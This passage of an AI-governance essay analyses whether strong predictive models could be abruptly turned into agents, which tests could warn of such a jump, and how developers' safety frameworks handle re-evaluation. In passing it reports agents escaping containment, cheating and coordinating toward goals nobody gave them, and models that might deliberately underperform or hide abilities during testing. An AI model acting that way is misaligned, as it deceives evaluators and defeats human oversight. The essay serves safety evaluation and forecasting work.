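The evidence so far doesn't settle how much agency prediction needs. Language models learned a great deal from text they didn't choose, and the 2025 paper cites protein structure prediction as the best-known scientific advance from non-agentic AI. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved through rewards for correct answers, not for changing anything outside the computer. That supports training a model to reason, but Branwen's claim requires more. The objection is probably strongest in fields where the important facts haven't been recorded, such as how a new drug behaves in the body or how an unfamiliar object responds to a robot's grip. A passive predictor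 could get much further ahead in weather or law, where records are plentiful.

### When the order of development matters

In the first setting, which is the situation in 2026, one cautious laboratory builds predictors while everyone else keeps building agents. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped containment to cheat at their tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody had given them.

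The cautious laboratory's choice then has little effect on the size of a jump. Other developers attach planners to their own predictors as those improve, so the overhang at the frontier stays about as large as it would have been. If the laboratory's predictor is half a year ahead of everyone else's and somebody steals it, the thief gains roughly half a year of progress in prediction. A five-year lead would be far more serious, but LawZero is unlikely to get one with $40 million. A good predictor could also make existing agents safer by screening their actions. Larks's advice to speed up agents adds little here, since companies would do so anyway.

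In the second setting, governments pause agents but let prediction continue. The order matters a great deal here because the gap keeps growing, as it did under the four-year ban in the simple growth model. The temptation to break the pause also grows each year. Someone who secretly adds a planner after one year gets about a year ahead of everyone else, while waiting until year five gives a lead closer to five years. The methods for building agents are public throughout the pause.

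*The Agency Overhang* gives the better advice for this setting. If governments also stop the training of larger predictors, the gain from breaking the pause stays about the same, and researchers can use the time to study agents built on old, weak models. The drawbacks are worse screening and slower progress in fields such as medicine. If governments let the training of larger predictors continue, they can limit the jump by securing the strongest predictors and lifting the pause in stages.

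A partial pause could be worse than either setting. Suppose one group of countries stops building agents and spends five years on predictors, while another group keeps building agents on weaker predictors. The second group would have well-tested planners and people who know how to fit them to a new model. If it then stole the first group's best predictor, it could add its planners to that predictor. The planners would still need some fitting, but the second group would have more practice at that than the first, which would have no recent experience with agents.

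## Which measurements would give warning of a jump

The scores of existing agents show a jump only after it has happened. Earlier warning has to come from testing the predictor and the parts someone might add to it, or from tracking what developers release and pay for. A useful warning sign appears early enough for people to act, and does not appear when no jump is coming.

### Predicting and acting on the same tasks

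A tester can measure the gap between prediction and action by scoring a model twice on the same tasks. The model first predicts each next step in records of experts doing the tasks, and then does the tasks itself. If the prediction score rises much faster than the task score over several successive models, the models are gaining knowledge that agents don't use.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to get the first score for language models with little computation. The model reads an expert's solution without writing anything, and a program records how highly the model ranked each word the expert used and how certain it was. Patel's team combined 80 such statistics into one score and tested it on 18 models and six difficult benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. On benchmarks not used to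 build the score, its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.81 with their actual results, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by how well the models predicted ordinary web text.

Models that predict expert solutions well can usually produce good solutions too, so a wide gap between the two abilities would be unusual. Alarm would be reasonable if a model predicted expert work far better than expected from its own results, and its successor showed an even wider gap.

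Some of the gap appears even when no part is missing, because an expert's record puts the model back on track after every wrong prediction and nothing does that when the model works alone. A model that predicts 95% of steps correctly would complete only 13% of 40-step tasks if every wrong step were fatal. The tester should therefore calculate the success rate that the step accuracy implies and check whether the actual rate is lower. If the model completes 2% of the tasks instead of 13%, something other than prediction is probably holding it back. The test can also miss a real shortfall, because a step that differs from the expert's may be just as good, and counting it as wrong makes the implied success rate too low.

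### Adding a simple planner to a frozen model

Another test is to add the same simple planner, or the same small amount of fine-tuning, to each new predictor and record how much it helps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The paper forecast that agents with the simple scaffold would reach 54% in January 2026, so the better scaffold raised the score by more than a year of forecast progress.

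A gain of that size on many kinds of task at once would be alarming, especially if the previous predictor had gained almost nothing from the same planner. That would suggest that predictions had just become accurate enough to plan with.

A scaffold can raise a model's score without drawing on any unused ability. The best scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified often contain advice written for that test, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing test cases, and they typically use more computing power per task. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues in which stronger models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, the scaffolds helped GPT-5.4-mini more than the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. A large gain may therefore mean only that the model was weak. One check is to run the same scaffold on a much worse model. If that model scores nearly as well, the score comes mostly from the scaffold's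 code.

A small gain from adding a planner doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the tester may have picked a bad planner. For example, adding search halved the robot agent MR.Q's score on one set of tasks until researchers changed how it estimated value. Low scores are also less reassuring if the model might suspect it is being tested or deliberately underperform.

### Success in many attempts

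If a model solves a task once in fifty attempts, a planner that recognises good attempts could make it succeed regularly, and so could reinforcement learning. A tester can let the model try each task 256 times and compare the share of tasks it solves at least once with the share it solves on the first attempt. If those shares were 60% and 5% on agent tasks, the gap would be alarming, particularly if a program can check whether the model succeeded, because the same program could supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

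Lucky guesses can inflate the first number, as they did on AIME problems. On long tasks, the test is more likely to miss ability the model has. A model that gets 95% of steps right would complete a 200-step task about once in 28,000 attempts if any error made the whole attempt fail, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. But a change that raised its accuracy to 99% per step would let it succeed 13% of the time. A tester can partly avoid this problem by starting the model at several points in an expert's record and asking it to complete only the next 20 steps.

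### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

On some tasks, language models do no better than chance until they predict text well enough, and then they start to improve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a way to forecast that point using only models that had not reached it. Fine-tuning on examples of the task let weaker models succeed, and with more examples, even weaker ones did.

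Their method describes each model by its loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. After fine-tuning on D examples, the model's accuracy is

A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

Here B is the accuracy from guessing, E(D) is the loss at which the model starts to do better than that, and A is how quickly accuracy then rises. The threshold depends on the number of examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

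The researchers fine-tune many small models on different amounts of data and fit A, B, k, α and C to the results. They then reduce D to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

For example, suppose models start to succeed at a task at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, at 2.0 after 1,600 and at 1.9 after 400. If every fourfold cut in the data keeps lowering the threshold by 0.1, the threshold will be 1.6 with about six examples. A forecaster would then expect models to do the task from a prompt alone once their loss falls to 1.6.

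Snell's team tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used copies saved at different stages of training, which gave them models with many levels of loss without having to train new ones. They fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter models and used the larger ones to check the forecasts. They then removed the best of the small models, a few at a time, to see how early a forecast could still succeed.

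| Task | How far ahead, in training compute | How far ahead, in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 4.3 times | 12 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times | 11 months |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The times assume that training compute for leading models grows 4.5 times a year, the middle of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate.

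The team counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true threshold, and its forecasts succeeded on all four tasks when all the small models were included. A forecast within that margin can still be far off in model size. In a further experiment, the team used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to forecast success on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of them. The forecast threshold was 0.15 below that model's loss, which corresponded to a model with about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 could make the forecast size wrong by a factor of nearly three. The team gave a range of 250 to 500 billion parameters, but could not check the forecast because no LLaMA 2 model was that large.

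Also, larger models could already do the four main tasks, so the researchers were predicting something that had already happened. OpenAI had forecast abilities across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but those abilities had already begun to appear.

Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents because an agent has to combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning draws out ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of something new. Only the first would be an overhang. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for telling the two apart.

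A laboratory could apply the same design to a video model. It could fit a small planner to several saved copies of the model, using 10, 50 and 250 hours of robot data, and estimate how good the model must be before the planner works. The RoboJEPA tests suggest that such thresholds exist, since only the most heavily trained models could push an object towards a target.

### The cost of converting a predictor

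The formula for E(D) also gives the amount of data a model needs. In the example, a model with a loss of 2.0 needs 1,600 examples and one with a loss of 1.8 needs only 100. Better predictors should therefore take less data to convert, and a tester can track how quickly that amount falls. If the data needed for the same result fell tenfold from one predictor to the next, and the compute fell with it, then after one or two more predictors, anyone with a few examples might be able to do the conversion.

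A fair comparison measures how much robot data each predictor needs to reach the same result. RoboJEPA's planner used over 100 times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2's, but it was also built for a harder task, working from a single photograph. The comparison also has to count human help, such as photographs of intermediate steps. If V-JEPA 2's successor needed only six hours of robot data but twice as many of these photographs, it would not clearly be easier to convert.

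A tester should count the data needed to reach, say, 80% success on a fixed set of tasks. The Dreamer 4 tests with limited action data measured only whether predictions improved after conversion, which is not enough to give warning of a jump.

### Forecasts from trends and from inside the network

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores, using data on 38 language models. The best methods estimated a model's general ability from its release date, then used that estimate to predict its score. Their typical error for leading models was 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 12 or 13 for forecasts made directly from the date or training compute. In February 2025 the team forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

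A method that assumes a trend will continue cannot predict a jump. But it shows what normal progress would look like, which helps people recognise a jump soon after it happens.

Forecasts that use more than past scores may work further ahead. Patel and colleagues tracked how well a model predicted expert solutions early in its training and used this to forecast its later accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. At recent rates of growth, compute takes almost two years to increase that much. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a study that used simpler, related tasks to forecast abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. The study found these abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

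Measurements inside the network might give an earlier warning than any test score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small language models on an invented language and forecast when each would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A model must first learn to look back at the previous word. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, when this simpler skill appeared predicted almost perfectly which runs would learn to continue patterns first. The simpler skill appeared a median of 975 training steps in advance, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The ordinary training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

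Howe then changed the language so that looking back at the previous word was useful even without the full skill, and trained ten models that could not learn the full skill. The alarm went off for all ten. When Howe set the alarm to go off only if the model's output also showed the first traces of the full skill, the false alarms disappeared. In models that did learn the skill, the alarm still came a median of 1,900 steps before the jump.

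These were tiny models learning a skill whose mechanism researchers already understood, and it is unclear what the equivalent early component would be for planning over a whole day's work. Any of the tests in this section could also give false alarms. Wang and colleagues more than doubled a video generator's prediction score by adding an action input and training it further, and a model that is useless for planning might improve just as much. Before trusting a test, a laboratory should try it on systems it knows cannot plan.

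### Signs that outsiders can see

Outsiders can notice when a developer releases a world model with an action input. The most worrying model would accept many kinds of action and let users state goals in words, since a planner would then need little else. An interface for steering a camera through a generated landscape is a much weaker sign, because the developer may just be selling a video game. The history of language models suggests this kind of sign can come very early. These models could use web browsers and plugins in 2023, but the time horizons METR measured for them rose only from five minutes to nine between March 2023 and May 2024.

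A second public sign is a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning or search. If their share of a developer's computing power rose from a few percent to a third within a year, agents would probably start to improve faster. The first reasoning models were a sign of such a shift. Between the release of o1-preview in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the best time horizon doubled almost four times, compared with twice on the old trend. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so outsiders often learn of a shift only from the product. A large share also suggests that converting the predictor takes a lot of computing power, which makes faster gradual improvement more likely than a jump.

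Outsiders can see when a strong predictor's weights are released, and from then on many more people can try to convert it into an agent. A release is most worrying if somebody has recently found a cheap conversion method that the original developer had not tried. The release alone is little evidence of whether conversion will work. Meta released the weights of LLaMA 2 in 2023, and no jump in agents' capabilities followed. It is probably best to run the other tests before a release, since nobody can take the weights back afterwards.

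### What the tests would have shown in the past

The table applies the four laboratory tests to two past cases, using published results. The first column covers the period before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The second covers the period before the V-JEPA 2 robot results of 2025, except where it gives a later date.

| Test | Before reasoning models | Before the V-JEPA 2 robots |
|---|---|---|
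| Gap between predicting and acting | Wide from March 2023, giving 18 months' notice | Video quality would have favoured Cosmos, which then failed most tasks |
| Gain from adding a planner | Close to zero for AutoGPT on harder questions, so no notice | Appeared only with the results themselves |
| Success in many attempts | High in mathematics and programming by the end of 2023, giving at least eight months' notice | Weak even in 2026, when the best of 16 plans succeeded 59% of the time and a random one 50% |
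| Cost of conversion | Often below 1% of training compute by 2023, with no clear fall | Fell from a million robot recordings to 62 hours in one step, with no notice |

For language models, the gap between predicting and acting gave the earliest warning, but it was little help in deciding when to respond. The warning would have begun when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and continued for years while agents improved gradually.

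Testing whether a model succeeds at least once in many attempts would have been the most informative measurement. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues includes a system that picked the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem, and AlphaCode, which chose among thousands of candidate programs. Both showed that models could sometimes produce answers much better than their usual ones. Mathematics and programming were also where reasoning models later improved most. The test would have been little help in predicting performance on longer tasks, where o1-preview's time horizon was only slightly longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

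Developers would have learned more than the public did from adding a planner or a little training to a frozen model. A laboratory that ran something like DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on its own predictor in early 2024 might have seen the jump in mathematics months before anyone outside. But even developers may get little notice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after internal tests over the previous few days.

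The robot results would have caused a false alarm. V-JEPA 2's planner beat Octo on most tasks with far less robot data, so anyone watching for a large gain from little data would have expected rapid progress. A year later, RoboJEPA still failed most pick-and-place attempts without photographs of the intermediate steps.

### What developers' safety frameworks require

Leading developers have published rules for testing their models for dangerous abilities. The parts of these rules that matter most for a capability overhang are how hard testers must try to draw out what a model can do (elicitation) and whether they must retest a model when somebody finds a better scaffold.

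OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Testers have to use the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses requests and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning. The company treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. If a model might be hiding its abilities, testers have to find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit.

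OpenAI's rules may also require new tests of an existing model when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it, releases its weights, adds significant new features, or builds a much more capable agent, even for internal use. A better scaffold written by an outsider does not automatically lead to new tests. OpenAI says it follows developments in elicitation and reassesses its tests "as needed", which leaves the timing to its own judgement.

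Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers try to give a model suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it and not just the model itself. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if that version is substantially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for its safety. Google also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous levels, to catch a model that might reach a dangerous level before its next assessment, and may test more often if progress speeds up.

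Earlier rules had fixed schedules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's rules of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found this left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

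The same 2024 revision dropped a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and another that required a sixfold safety buffer, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to say exactly how large a buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues had recommended a buffer because later additions can make a model much more capable, which also makes the buffer's size hard to choose. On particular tests, several additions in their survey helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, so a sixfold buffer would not have covered them.

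Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks in certain areas. The regular reports cover all publicly available models, so Anthropic can use them to reconsider an old model when new scaffolds appear. But time horizons are doubling every 110 days, so between reports six months apart, the tasks agents can handle become about three times as long, even without a jump.

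All three companies mainly respond to new or improved models, but in the feared case the predictor stays the same and somebody adds a planner to it. A video model without an action input would also do badly on tests of hacking or AI research, so it might seem harmless until someone turned it into an agent. A developer could cover this case by listing its strongest predictors, including those it doesn't sell as agents, and testing each one every few months with the best planner then available. This would cost far less than training a new model and would measure the overhang directly.
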